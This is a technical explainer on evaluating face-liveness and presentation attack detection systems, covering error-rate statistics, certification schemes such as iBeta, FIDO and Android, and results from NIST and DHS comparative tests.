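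A test in which no attack succeeds does not show that the true error rate is zero. If a species has a true APCER of *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent presentations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a detector misses none of 150 attack presentations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is 1.98%. A detector that misses one attack in 50 has about a one-in-20 chance of missing none of the 150. With 300 presentations and no misses, the limit is 0.99%.

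The rule of three, 3/*n*, gives nearly the same answers as the exact limit. In the talk *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, NIST statistician Iyer (2015) considers it satisfactory for about 30 or more trials. With ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. Greater confidence requires more trials, because the limit at 99% confidence is about 4.6/*n*.

Commercial tests can be small by this measure. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), the laboratory's Level 2 liveness test used 750 presentations of five species, an average of 150 each, and allowed up to 1% of attacks to succeed. Even if none of the 150 attacks using one species succeeds, the test cannot show with 95% confidence that the true success rate for that species is below 1%. That would take about 300 independent presentations of each species. Pooling all 750 would give an upper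 limit of 0.4%, but only for the average across species, which has the weakness described above.

Error margins can mislead when a test records no errors. NIST's tables give one algorithm's miss rate for silicone masks as "0 ± 0", from 207 images. Ngan and colleagues calculated the margin by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and measuring how much the error rate varies between them. If the results contain no misses, neither can the samples, so the margin is always zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.4% for the miss rate, provided the images are independent. FIDO uses bootstrapping for its false accept and false reject rates but switches to a version of the rule of three for false accepts when there are no errors.

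When errors do occur, testers can use the rule of 30, which requires at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate lies within 30% of the measured one. Testing a detector with an expected BPCER of 1% therefore takes about 3,000 genuine presentations, and ISO/IEC recommend exceeding this minimum. The 1,000 genuine faces in the threshold example are too few, because 10 errors would leave the true BPCER uncertain by roughly half in either direction. Iyer warns against testing until the thirtieth error occurs, because the size of the test then depends on chance. The tester should calculate the number of presentations beforehand from the expected rate.

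ISO/IEC note that a tester does not need a very large number of presentations to establish that an attack type succeeds reproducibly. A few successes with the same instrument are enough to reveal a weakness, whereas it takes hundreds of failed attacks to put a low upper limit on the risk.

### Why one artefact shown many times is weak evidence

All these limits assume independent trials. If a laboratory makes one poor mask and shows it 150 times, the detector may catch it every time for the same reason, and the tester will have learned little about the species as a whole. ISO/IEC say that the uncertainty within a species depends on the number of artefacts and the number of individuals. Instruments made in the same way differ, as do the people they copy and the people who present them.

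The same problem exists in ordinary biometric tests. Mansfield and Wayman (2002) explain in *Biometric Testing Best Practices* that ten samples from each of 100 people are not statistically equivalent to one sample from each of 1,000. The number of people matters more than the number of attempts, so they advise recruiting as many people as is practical before collecting repeated samples from each.

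Ten masks shown 15 times each make the size of the effect clear. If every presentation were independent, 150 clean results would give an upper limit of 2%. If the outcome depended entirely on the mask, the test would contain only ten independent results, and the limit would be 26%. The truth lies somewhere between. Statisticians often approximate it with an effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

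Here *m* is the number of presentations per artefact and *r* is the correlation between results from the same artefact. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 150 presentations to the equivalent of about 63 independent ones and raises the limit to nearly 5%. The tester cannot estimate *r* from a test with no misses, which is a good reason to make more artefacts instead of presenting the same ones again.

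If a test records any errors, the tester can allow for the dependence by resampling whole people or artefacts. FIDO's procedure for false rejections draws test subjects at random, with replacement, then draws from each subject's transactions, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. This accounts for the possibility that a few people may cause most of the errors, but it does not fully solve the problem. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), who studied face matching, found that confidence intervals are hard to get right when the data are dependent and errors are rare, and both conditions are common in PAD tests.

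### From the detector to the whole system

An impostor's copy has to pass the detector and also match the victim. If 10% of the artefacts of one species pass PAD, and the matcher accepts 80% of those, then:

IAPAR = 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%

The 80% has to be measured on the artefacts that passed PAD, not on all artefacts, because those that fool the detector may be better or worse likenesses than the rest.

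IAPAR is the rate that matters most to a service worried about impostors, but it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the detector and how much from the matcher. A detector that passes 80% of artefacts and a matcher that accepts 10% of those together produce an IAPAR of 8%. That detector stops only a fifth of the artefacts, so an attacker with a closer likeness could succeed far more often. Buyers should ask for APCER as well, if the product allows the tester to measure it.

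A system can also achieve an excellent IAPAR by rejecting nearly everybody. To expose this, the 2023 edition of the standard added the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR), which is IAPAR plus the whole system's false reject rate at the same threshold. If the system above wrongly rejects 3% of genuine users, then:

RIAPAR = 8% + 3% = 11%

The false reject rate has to include genuine users whom the detector rejects, as well as those whom the matcher fails to recognise. The 2020 paper on make-up attacks used an earlier formula, 1 + (IAPMR − (1 − FNMR)), which simplifies to IAPMR + FNMR. IAPMR is an older name for IAPAR, and FNMR is the matcher's false non-match rate, so the formula omits genuine users whom the detector rejects.

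ISO/IEC illustrate this with three thresholds. A very strict threshold accepts no attacks but rejects 65% of genuine users, for a RIAPAR of 65%. A lenient one accepts 41% of attacks but rejects only 1% of genuine users, for a RIAPAR of 42%. In a separate example, a well-chosen threshold accepts 3% of attacks and rejects 4% of genuine users, for a RIAPAR of 7%.

ID R&D gives an invented example with 10,000 genuine samples and 1,000 attacks. The detector flags 420 genuine samples as attacks and passes 4 attacks. The matcher then rejects 5 more genuine samples and accepts 3 of the 4 attacks. The false reject rate is 4.25% and IAPAR is 0.3%, which add up to a RIAPAR of 4.55%. The detector's false alarms account for 4.2 of those 4.55 percentage points. The company uses this to argue for its own passive detection, which it says causes fewer false alarms. An invented example cannot support that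 claim, but false alarms will make up most of RIAPAR in any system that has many of them and few successful attacks.

RIAPAR has its own weakness because it treats one percentage point of accepted attacks as equal to one point of rejected users. A system with an IAPAR of 8% and a false reject rate of 3% scores the same as one with 1% and 10%. Oddly, ISO/IEC forbid adding or averaging APCER and BPCER for the detector but require a sum for the whole system. The sum does no harm if both parts are reported with it, but it should never be reported alone.

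Neither IAPAR nor RIAPAR measures concealment. For systems that verify a claimed identity, ISO/IEC defines the concealer attack presentation reject rate, the share of concealment attacks that end in rejection. For watchlists, it defines a rate for attacks in which the system fails to return the concealer's identity. A higher value of either rate means that more attacks succeeded, although the reject rate could be misread as the share of attacks the system stopped.

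### Repeated tries

Most systems let people try again. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Five is a realistic number because FIDO requires remote face systems to stop after five transactions. FIDO advises laboratories to switch this limit off during certification tests, so the published rate is for one transaction.

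A transaction may contain several attempts. Before making a decision, the system may ask for another picture, for instance because the room is too dark. If a vendor's 2% applies to a single attempt, and each of five transactions allows three full attempts, an attacker has 15 chances. Assuming again that attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26%. The ISO/IEC standard requires reports on verification systems to describe the number and length of presentations in a transaction, what happens after the last failure and what feedback the user gets.

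But real tries are seldom independent. If the 2% comes from two artefacts in 100 that always succeed while the other 98 never do, an attacker who tries the same artefact five times still has a 2% chance of success. Only a test that lets attackers try several times in a row, as they could in real use, can measure the actual risk.

Genuine users benefit from second tries too, but less than they would if the tries were independent. With a BPCER of 3%, independent tries would leave only 0.09% of users flagged twice. But a user flagged because the room is dim will probably be flagged again a minute later.

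### When attacks are rare

APCER and BPCER do not tell an operator how likely it is that an alarm is real. That also depends on the base rate, the share of sessions that are attacks. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are attacks, APCER is 2% and BPCER is 3%:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Genuine sessions | 2,997 | 96,903 | 99,900 |
| Total | 3,095 | 96,905 | 100,000 |

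The detector catches nearly every attack, but only 98 of its 3,095 alarms, about one in 32, come from real attacks. Staff who treated every alarm as proof of fraud would wrongly accuse 2,997 customers, so an alarm justifies only another check when attacks are this rare.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

*b*(1 − APCER) / [*b*(1 − APCER) + (1 − *b*) × BPCER]

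With ten times as many attacks, about 25% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Cutting BPCER to 0.3% while attacks stayed rare would have almost the same effect. Cutting APCER to zero would barely change the share, because the detector misses only two attacks.

Laboratory tests contain far more attacks than most services see. NIST's test had about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine presentations, so the proportion of alarms that are correct in such a test is a poor guide to daily use. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. In the example above, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of sessions, while the one that catches 98 of the 100 attacks would be right in only 97%.

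The effect of a stricter threshold also depends on the base rate. If the operator lowered APCER from 2% to 1% and BPCER rose from 3% to 8% as a result, the system would stop one more attack on average and wrongly flag another 4,995 genuine sessions.

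## Planning a test and reading a certificate

A tester has to decide what the system is for before choosing anything else, because the right threshold depends on how people will use it.

### From the use to the pass rule

The bank that opens accounts remotely needs to test with artefacts that copy real people closely enough to pass the matcher. If it also searches for duplicate customers, it needs a separate concealment test. The test conditions also need to match the use, with customers' own phones, ordinary rooms and no staff.

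Next, the tester decides what to test. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) distinguishes tests of the detector alone, of the capture unit that contains it, and of the full system with the matcher. A detector-only test makes products easier to compare. But ISO/IEC warn that even slight changes in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, so the bank needs a full-system test with its own app before launch.

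The number of presentations grows in proportion to the number of species, so the tester has to choose species selectively. The FIDO Alliance requires 14 species, six that need little skill and eight that need more. The laboratory must tailor four of the harder eight to the product's technology. Tailoring matters because an attack that fails against a depth sensor may work well against an ordinary camera.

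FIDO's laboratories recruit 15 target people, whose traits the artefacts copy. They make one artefact per person for each of 14 species, 210 in all, and present each one in ten transactions, which gives 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in total. At FIDO's recommended maximum of 30 seconds each, the presentations take 17.5 hours, so making and checking the artefacts is probably most of the work. Using 30 people with five transactions each would also give 150 per species and would provide stronger evidence, but it would require twice as many artefacts.

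*Measure biometric unlock security*, Google's Android test protocol for phone makers, requires at least ten people and ten tries each. It recommends aiming for a 5% margin of error, which by its estimate takes 385 tries per person, or about 32 hours of testing for ten people. The real uncertainty is larger because the 3,850 tries involve only ten people.

Any detector looks good when it is tested with poor artefacts. FIDO's laboratories must therefore check that the artefacts are good enough, for example by showing that another system, one without PAD, matches them to the people they imitate. Android treats a test as invalid if its artefacts could not pass such a check.

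Testing with genuine users needs as much planning as testing with attacks. The rule of 30 gives the number of presentations, and the volunteers should use the phones and lighting that customers will have. The phone alone can make a large difference. In the test by Howard and colleagues, one detector rejected 66% of genuine users in low light on an iPhone 14, but only 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

Finally, the tester has to write down the pass rule before seeing any results. The rule should set the threshold, the highest acceptable error for any one species, and a limit on false alarms. It also has to specify how to count non-responses, which can decide the outcome. Suppose a phone accepts 6 of 100 attacks and fails to capture enough data in another 40. FIDO counts those 40 as failed attacks, so the rate is 6%. Android leaves them out, so the rate is 6 of 60, or 10%. With a limit of 7%, the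 phone would pass under FIDO's rule but fail under Android's.

Chance also affects the result. Where FIDO's limit is 7%, it allows at most 10 successful attacks in 150 transactions. If the transactions were independent, a product with a true attack success rate of 10% for one species would still meet that limit about 11% of the time. If it were tested twice, it would have about a 20% chance of meeting the limit at least once.

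Commercial laboratories allow second runs. iBeta lets a vendor retry twice after failing its readiness review and once during the test itself, according to *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article in Biometric Update. Retrying is reasonable if the vendor has fixed the product in between, but a buyer should ask how many runs came before the pass.

### Stored images, volunteers or a live service

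A technology test runs detectors on a fixed collection of stored samples. It is the cheapest kind of test, and the tester can repeat it exactly with any number of products. It suits passive PAD but not active PAD, and ISO/IEC consider it generally impractical to store and replay synchronised signals from a detector with several sensors. Developers may have trained their products on public collections, so Howard and colleagues recommend new or secret data for evaluating commercial systems.

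In a scenario test, volunteers use the system in a simulated application. This costs more and is harder to repeat, but the tester controls the conditions and knows which presentations are attacks. Howard and colleagues photographed about half of their volunteers in an enclosure with controlled lighting, where a staff member guided them. All the volunteers also took a selfie without help, using an automatic app. The researchers then ran all nine detectors on the saved pictures, so the comparison was fair and kept some of the realism of live capture. This method works only for passive detectors.

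An operational test measures a live deployment with real users. It is the most realistic kind of test and the least repeatable. It is poorly suited to measuring APCER because the operator can't count attacks that nobody noticed, though authorised testers can stage attacks to supply known cases. A bank could use a technology test to draw up a shortlist and a scenario test to choose from it, then run an operational test only on the chosen product.

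### Grading the effort behind an attack

A detector that stops crude photographs may not stop an expensive mask, so testers also need a way to rank attacks by difficulty. Attack potential provides one. FIDO takes its factors from BEAT, a European research project on biometric testing:

| Factor | What the evaluator estimates | Grades, from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the attack takes, including preparation | Up to a day, a week, a month, or longer |
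| Expertise | How skilled the attacker must be | Layman, proficient, expert, several experts |
| Knowledge of the target | How secret the necessary information is | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical |
| Access to the target | How easily the attacker can get at the product | Easy, moderate, difficult |
| Equipment | What tools the attack needs | Standard, specialised, bespoke |
| Access to the trait | How hard it is to obtain the victim's face, print or iris pattern | Immediate, easy, moderate, difficult |

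BEAT scores each factor twice, once for working out an attack and once for carrying it out. An attack that takes an expert months to discover may take a layman an afternoon to copy, so a single score can overstate how hard the attack is once the method is public.

FIDO simplifies the scheme by ignoring the difference between discovering an attack and using it. It also assumes that attackers need only public information and can easily get the product, because anyone can buy one. These simplifications make sense for a phone but less so for a border gate, where an attacker has few chances to practise and guards may be watching.

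The remaining factors define three levels. A Level A attack takes a layman less than a day with standard equipment and an easily obtained trait, such as a face from a social media photograph. Level B covers attacks that take up to a week or need some proficiency, specialised equipment or a trait that is harder to get. Level C attacks need experts, bespoke equipment or more time. A single factor is enough to move an attack up a level.

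FIDO tests only Levels A and B, so its certificate is no evidence of resistance to Level C attacks, which include the most elaborate masks. The grades also go out of date. FIDO expects to revise them as knowledge of the attacks spreads, and in 2023 it added deepfake videos to both levels it tests.

The concept of attack potential comes from Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, published as ISO/IEC 15408. A PAD test measures how often chosen attacks succeed, whereas a Common Criteria evaluator looks for an attack that works and rates the effort it takes. A product can therefore fail a Common Criteria evaluation because of one reproducible attack that takes little effort, even if attacks on it rarely succeed on average.

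The ISO/IEC 19989 series, *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems*, adapts Common Criteria to biometrics. Its third part (ISO/IEC, 2020) adds requirements for developers and evaluators of PAD, but only for products that use a single type of trait. *SD BIO v1.1*, from the international technical group Biometric iTC, is a supporting document for such evaluations. A government agency buying border gates may want this kind of evaluation because it examines the product's security more broadly, but the agency still needs measured error rates to predict queues and false alarms.

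### The main schemes compared

iBeta defined its three test levels itself, and they are not part of the ISO/IEC standard. iBeta's *Verigram PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes Level 1 as covering simple, readily available methods. Level 2 allows up to $300 for each of five species, according to Biometric Update's *RealSense, Unikrew, Pixel confirmed to iBeta biometric PAD Level 2*. Level 3, which iBeta announced in June 2025 for face systems only, relaxes the limits on time and money. Biometric Update's *Incode aces iBeta Level 3 biometric PAD test* reports a Level 3 test of 900 attacks on two devices.

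FIDO runs one programme for biometric components, such as the fingerprint reader in a phone, and another for software that compares a selfie with an identity document. Android divides phone sensors into three classes, with Class 3 the strongest.

| Scheme | Attacks | Effort | Most attacks that may succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta Level 1 | Confirm with iBeta | Simple, readily available methods | Confirm with iBeta |
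| iBeta Level 2 | 5 species, 150 each | $300 and 24 hours of testing per species | 1% in 2022 (confirm current limit) |
| iBeta Level 3 | 3 species, 450 attacks per device in one test | Looser limits, attacks tailored to the product | Confirm with iBeta |
| FIDO component, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 14 species, 150 each | Levels A and B | 15% for each species |
| FIDO component, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 14 species, 150 each | Levels A and B | 7% for each species |
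| FIDO face verification, Levels 1 and 2 | 14 species, 150 each | Levels A and B | 7% for each species, under 4% overall |
| Android Class 3 | At least 100 per species | Levels A and B | 7% overall, 7% for Level A, 20% for Level B, 40% for any one species |
| Android Class 2 | At least 100 per species | Levels A and B | 20% overall, 20% for Level A, 30% for Level B, 40% for any one species |
| Android Class 1 | At least 100 per species | Levels A and B | 30% overall, 30% for Level A, 40% for Level B, 40% for any one species |
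| ISO/IEC 30107-4 (2024) | Profile for testing mobile devices, which includes FIDO's PAD test requirements | As in the scheme that uses it | Awards no certificate |

In the last column, iBeta's limit applies to the detector, while FIDO's and Android's apply to the whole system. A given percentage is therefore easier to meet under FIDO or Android when the artefacts and number of attempts are the same.

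Level names can also mislead. A FIDO face verification product at Level 2 has met the same PAD requirements as one at Level 1. Level 2 has a stricter limit on ordinary matching errors, requiring a false accept rate below 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 100.

Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that 7% is too high for Android's top class and that the limit should be closer to 1%. The 40% allowed for a single species is a more serious weakness, since attackers can choose that species. Google strongly recommends a limit of 7% for every species in Class 3 but doesn't require it. FIDO's BioLevel 2 requires it, which makes it the safer benchmark.

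Android does tie the limits to what a sensor may do. Under Android's Compatibility Definition, the binding rules for phone makers, only Class 3 sensors may unlock the cryptographic keys that apps store, and apps cannot use Class 1 sensors at all. A phone with a Class 3 sensor can go up to 72 hours before requiring a PIN or password, compared with 24 hours for the other classes. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats* adds that an independent laboratory must measure the rate of successful attacks. A bank whose app relies on the phone's sensor should accept only Class 3 and, if it can, ask for the result for each species.

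These figures can change between versions. In 2020 FIDO tightened its limit to 7%, and a year later it split the programme into levels with limits of 15% and 7%. It also raised the number of Level B species from six to eight and cut the number of target people from 25 to 15. iBeta has also changed how it describes Level 2. In its *FacePhi PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2022), the 24 hours referred to the time needed to create an artefact, but by December 2025 iBeta was using the same figure for the testing time. Buyers should therefore compare the version and date of the requirements as well as the level.

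### Reading a confirmation letter line by line

A short letter from the laboratory is often the only evidence a vendor publishes. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025) covers a face detector from the company Iris ID. It opens by stating that iBeta is accredited by NVLAP, a NIST programme that accredits laboratories. The accreditation means iBeta is competent to run the test, not that NIST has tested or approved the product.

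The next lines identify the product as version 2.5.3 of the FacePAD algorithm, which iBeta tested on Iris ID's own iBar 600E device through a demonstration application on a Windows 11 PC. A buyer who plans to use another camera, a later version or their own application needs further evidence. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025), written five months earlier, covers the same device but version 2.4.2 of the algorithm, so the two letters together do not show that either version passed both levels.

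iBeta then describes the attacks as "mid-level". The people whose faces the testers copied cooperated and were willing to provide high-quality samples, which makes the test harder than many real attacks. However, the letter gives no number of people. For iBeta's *EyeVerify PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2021), the laboratory used six, three on each of two phones. If the numbers were similar here, the result would be weak evidence about how the detector handles other faces.

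The testers alternated one genuine presentation with three attacks until they had made 150 attacks and 50 genuine presentations for each species, or until 24 hours had passed. All 750 attacks failed, for an APCER of 0%. Even if every presentation was independent, the true rate for any one species could be almost 2%. iBeta doesn't name the five species, so a buyer worried about a particular kind of mask can't tell whether the test included it.

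The device displayed "Live", "Fake" or "Undecided", and only "Live" counted as a successful attempt. A detector could therefore achieve a perfect result against attacks by returning "Undecided" too often. The effect on genuine users would appear in the BPCER, but iBeta left that figure to its final report. The letter also omits the threshold. Iris ID's customers need both to judge the 0%, so they should ask the company for the full report.

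According to the last line, the product complies with Level 2 of testing to the ISO/IEC standard. This result covers only the five species tested in late 2025, not injection or attacks that nobody tried. Vendors sometimes claim more. In Biometric Update's *Jumio leads latest PAD assessments from iBeta with Level 2 compliance*, a Jumio executive says that passing Level 2 shows the company's technology can withstand attacks "from deepfakes to injection attacks". iBeta had tested one version of Jumio's software on one iPhone, and a PAD test cannot support the claim about injection.

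FIDO publishes more for its face verification programme. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists iProov's Dynamic Liveness 9.0.3 with a false reject rate of 0.14% and an IAPAR of 0.00%, so a buyer can see that the system did not stop the attacks by rejecting everyone. The entry also gives the laboratory, the version of the requirements and an expiry date in January 2028. FIDO's certification of biometric components has included the IAPAR level, its limit and the test environment since 2021 (FIDO Alliance, 2024). The full laboratory report remains confidential unless the vendor shares it.

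### Tuning to the test, and testers who adapt

Fixed levels give buyers a minimum standard. A product that cannot stop a simple photograph should fail, and a small company without a laboratory can require a certificate instead of running a test. Fixed budgets and numbers of attacks also make results easier to compare, but not fully comparable. ISO/IEC caution that another laboratory may not reproduce the same error rates, and FIDO's secretariat has to check that laboratories use roughly equivalent species of attack instrument.

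However, vendors can prepare for a known test. FIDO's laboratories must tell the vendor well in advance how they will make every species, including the four tailored to the product, so the vendor can train its detector on the same kinds of artefact. The result may be accurate for those species but a poor guide to others, because detectors made large errors on unseen attacks in the leave-one-attack-out experiments.

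Certificates also do little to separate the products that pass. iProov and Iris ID have both published attack success rates of zero. Biometric Update's *Yoti's passive biometric liveness detection first to pass iBeta Level 3* reported the first pass at iBeta's hardest level, and other products soon passed too. One of them, Shufti's, was announced with an APCER and a BPCER of 0% before iBeta posted its letter, according to Biometric Update's *Shufti biometric PAD clears iBeta Level 3 with 0 errors*. These detectors may be very good, but a buyer can't use scores of zero to rank them.

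In red-teaming, a team of authorised attackers studies the product, tries an attack and adapts to the response. This is much closer to how a determined criminal works. Some schemes already include elements of red-teaming. At Level 3, iBeta's testers learn about the client's product and have time to think about each attempt. Android requires a calibration phase in which testers look for the product's weakest point before they measure anything.

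A red team can find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks would miss, but its results are hard to compare because they depend on the team's skill, the time it had and what the vendor told it. If the team finds nothing, the buyer learns only that this team failed with the resources it had. The proportion of attempts that succeeded isn't an error rate, since the team abandons ideas that fail and repeats those that work.

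A good contract fixes the budget and the information given to the testing team, and requires a log of every attempt, including failures. When an attack works, the team should rate its attack potential and then stop changing it. Other testers can then measure how often it succeeds, using new artefacts that imitate people who played no part in finding it. Reusing the original artefacts would make the measured rate too high, because the team chose the attack for its success on them.

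The vendor will then want to fix the fault and repeat the test. Repeating the same attack can confirm the repair, but the vendor may simply have added that attack to the training data, so the team also needs time to look for a new attack.

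## Face systems: what the NIST and Homeland Security tests found

Buyers can learn more from large comparative tests than from certificates, because the organisers run many products through the same test and publish the failures too. Two US agencies have run such tests on face systems. NIST tested software on stored images in 2023, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since tested commercial products with hundreds of volunteers at a laboratory in Maryland.

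### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

In January and February 2023, Ngan and colleagues accepted up to two passive algorithms from any developer worldwide, and received 82 from 45 developers. All 82 were designed to detect impersonation, and 27 also had a separate function for detecting evasion. The team ran them on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. NIST kept the images on its own computers, so developers could not train on them.

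Almost all the images were still photographs from a fixed colour camera. Each showed one cooperative person with a neutral expression, which is more like a passport photograph than a selfie taken at home. The error rates are therefore a better guide to which attacks are hard to detect than to how well a product would work in a banking app.

NIST first planned to keep every attack type secret, to discourage developers from tuning their software to the test. After seeing the results, it named only the types that several developers could detect well: photographs and screen replays, flexible silicone masks that cover the whole head, and protective face masks. It identifies the others only by number. Public sources describe all of them, so developers had a fair chance to prepare.

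The table gives the share of attacks that the best and tenth-best algorithms each missed when the threshold flagged 1% of genuine images. A dash means NIST used that attack type only in the evasion test.

| Attack type | Impersonation, best | Impersonation, tenth | Evasion, best | Evasion, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen replay | 0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 51% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 6% | 83% |
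| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 5% | 68% |
| Protective face mask | – | – | 0% | 51% |
| Type 1 | 7% | 47% | 13% | 55% |
| Type 2 | – | – | 12% | 64% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 59% | 62% | 90% |
| Type 5 | – | – | 0% | 82% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 14% | 84% |
| Type 9 | – | – | 5.2% | 41% |

Four impersonation detection algorithms from three developers missed none of the 1,417 ordinary photograph and replay attacks. Type 4 attacks were hard for every algorithm to detect. Of the 619 Type 4 images, the best impersonation detector missed 13% and the best evasion detector missed 62%.

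Type 5 looks just as bad in the last column, but both algorithms from the Korean company Kakao Brain missed 2% or less of these attacks, while the next best missed 34%. A still picture evidently contains enough information to catch Type 5, but most developers had not learned to use it. Nobody has shown that a still picture is enough to catch Type 4, so catching it may require another kind of sensor.

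Most of the algorithms did far worse than the table suggests. For Type 1 impersonation, 43 of the 82 missed 90% or more of the attacks, and 13 missed every one. For five of those 13, the result reflects how NIST counts photographs that an algorithm fails to process. NIST treats each failure as an alarm. One of iProov's entries failed to process 1.6% of genuine photographs, so no useful threshold could bring its false alarms down to 1%. The same entry ranked first when NIST fixed the share of missed attacks instead of the false alarm rate. A buyer who sees a 100% miss rate in NIST's tables should check the non-response column before dismissing the product.

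Ngan and colleagues list every algorithm by name, so buyers can look up a vendor's results even for the unnamed attack types. The algorithms were prototypes from early 2023, so a vendor's current product may be very different. The attack types that defeated every algorithm are more likely to remain relevant than the ranking.

### Photographs without a visible edge

In the ordinary photograph and replay attacks, the image usually showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. NIST also tested a zoomed-in version that showed neither. One Alice Biometrics algorithm missed none of the ordinary attacks but about 6% or more of the zoomed-in ones. In the evasion test, one Kakao Brain algorithm's miss rate rose from 1.8% to 12% with the zoomed-in version, and one Aware algorithm's rose from 8% to 31%.

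Ngan and colleagues state that errors rose for all algorithms, but their evasion tables show that the miss rate for one developer, Face Direct, fell from 47% to 30%. The general rise still suggests that many detectors had learned to recognise a tablet's frame or a hand, a shortcut of the kind described earlier, and relied less on the surface of the face. ID R&D's best algorithm missed only 0.5% of the zoomed attacks, so the surface alone can be enough to detect them.

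A laboratory that tests only photographs with visible edges will overrate such detectors. Testers should treat the two framings as separate species.

### Video, and several algorithms together

A video contains many more images than a photograph, and it shows movement. To measure the benefit, Ngan and colleagues compared videos with stills from the same sessions, using 538 genuine presentations and 79 impersonation attacks. Of the ten algorithms that did best on video, seven missed a smaller share of attacks than they had on stills, with one improving from 9% to 3%. Two missed the same share, and one missed more, rising from 1% to 4%.

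These differences are small. With 79 attacks, each miss adds 1.3 percentage points, so a fall from 5% to 3% means one or two fewer missed attacks. Choosing the ten algorithms that did best on video also biases the comparison towards video. In the evasion test, which had 209 attack videos, seven of the ten leading algorithms again did better with video, but Aware's miss rate rose from 68% to 81%. A typical recording lasted 25 seconds, which is a long time to ask a customer to look at a phone. Buyers should not assume that a detector is better because it takes video.

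Combining algorithms brought much larger gains. The researchers added the scores that four algorithms gave the same image and applied a threshold to the total. On Type 1 impersonation, the four individually missed 7%, 10%, 13% and 18% of attacks but together missed only 0.4%, so they must have been missing largely different images. On Type 4, the combination missed 10%, compared with 13% for the best single algorithm, which suggests that all four were weak on many of the same images.

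Combining algorithms can also make detection worse. For evasion, four algorithms together cut the misses on Type 4 from 62% to 26%. But they missed 15% of the zoomed photographs, while one of the algorithms tested missed only 6%. They also missed 4% of Type 5, while one of the four missed none on its own. When only one algorithm detects an attack, the three uninformative scores can outweigh the useful one.

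The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose algorithms that had already done well on these images. Running all four impersonation detectors also takes considerable time and requires licences from four vendors. On NIST's computers, each detector took between 2.0 and 3.7 seconds per image, or about 11 seconds in total if they ran one after another. A bank could start with two detectors and check on its own data whether they miss different attacks.

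NIST did not test active PAD, depth or near-infrared sensors, or injection attacks, and its tests did not require anyone to operate an app. The DHS tests filled two of these gaps by adding active products and live users.

### The first Homeland Security test

The third track of DHS's Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) covered PAD. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, DHS selected 6 of 8 active products and 15 of 17 passive ones, and considered them broadly representative of the state of the art. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that about 660 volunteers took part as genuine users and that testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks.

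DHS divided the attacks into three classes, which the vendor Paravision (2026) describes in its account of the following round. Class A attacks, such as printouts and screen replays, take little effort. Class B attacks take moderate effort and include masks and cut-out photographs. Class C attacks need specialised hardware or more money.

Volunteers used the active products live, on phones the vendors had chosen, while the passive products analysed pictures DHS had collected beforehand. For both, DHS wanted BPCER and APCER below 3% on the phone with the highest error rate and, for APCER, against the attack species with the highest error rate. When a product gave no response, DHS counted a genuine user as rejected but did not count an attack as successful.

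None of the active products met the limit for wrongly rejecting genuine users. Depending on the product and phone, they rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of them, and the median product accepted only 85%. The products were better at stopping attacks. Ten of the 12 combinations of product and phone met the limit for Class A attacks, but only six did for Classes B and C.

The passive products generally rejected far fewer genuine users. The median product wrongly rejected none, although the worst rejected 38%, and nine of the 15 met the limit. They did less well against attacks. Only 21 of 45 test combinations were within the limit, and fewer products met it as the attacks became more sophisticated.

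Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. Another product missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, while the median was 2%. These are the cheapest attacks in the test, so that product would have offered a bank very little protection. DHS admitted it even after screening the applicants, which is a good reason for buyers to ask for independent results even from established vendors.

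### The 2025 round, published in March 2026

DHS repeated the exercise in 2025 as the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), with 645 volunteers and 6 active and 12 passive products. For each measure, DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal. The BPCER threshold was 5%, looser than the earlier test's 3%.

Only one of the 12 passive products met the APCER threshold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That product, from Paravision, had an APCER of 1.7%. Paravision says the next-best passive product missed eight times as many attacks, or about 14%. Three of the six active products met the threshold. A product with an APCER of 3.3% passed, so the threshold was between 3.3% and about 14%.

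Results for genuine users showed the opposite pattern. Eight of the 12 passive products met the BPCER threshold, but only two of the six active ones did. Three vendors with strong results have published theirs:

| Product | Track | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected | Time measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | 18 seconds for the whole transaction |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds for the whole transaction |
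| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | 0.5% or less | 2.3 seconds of processing |

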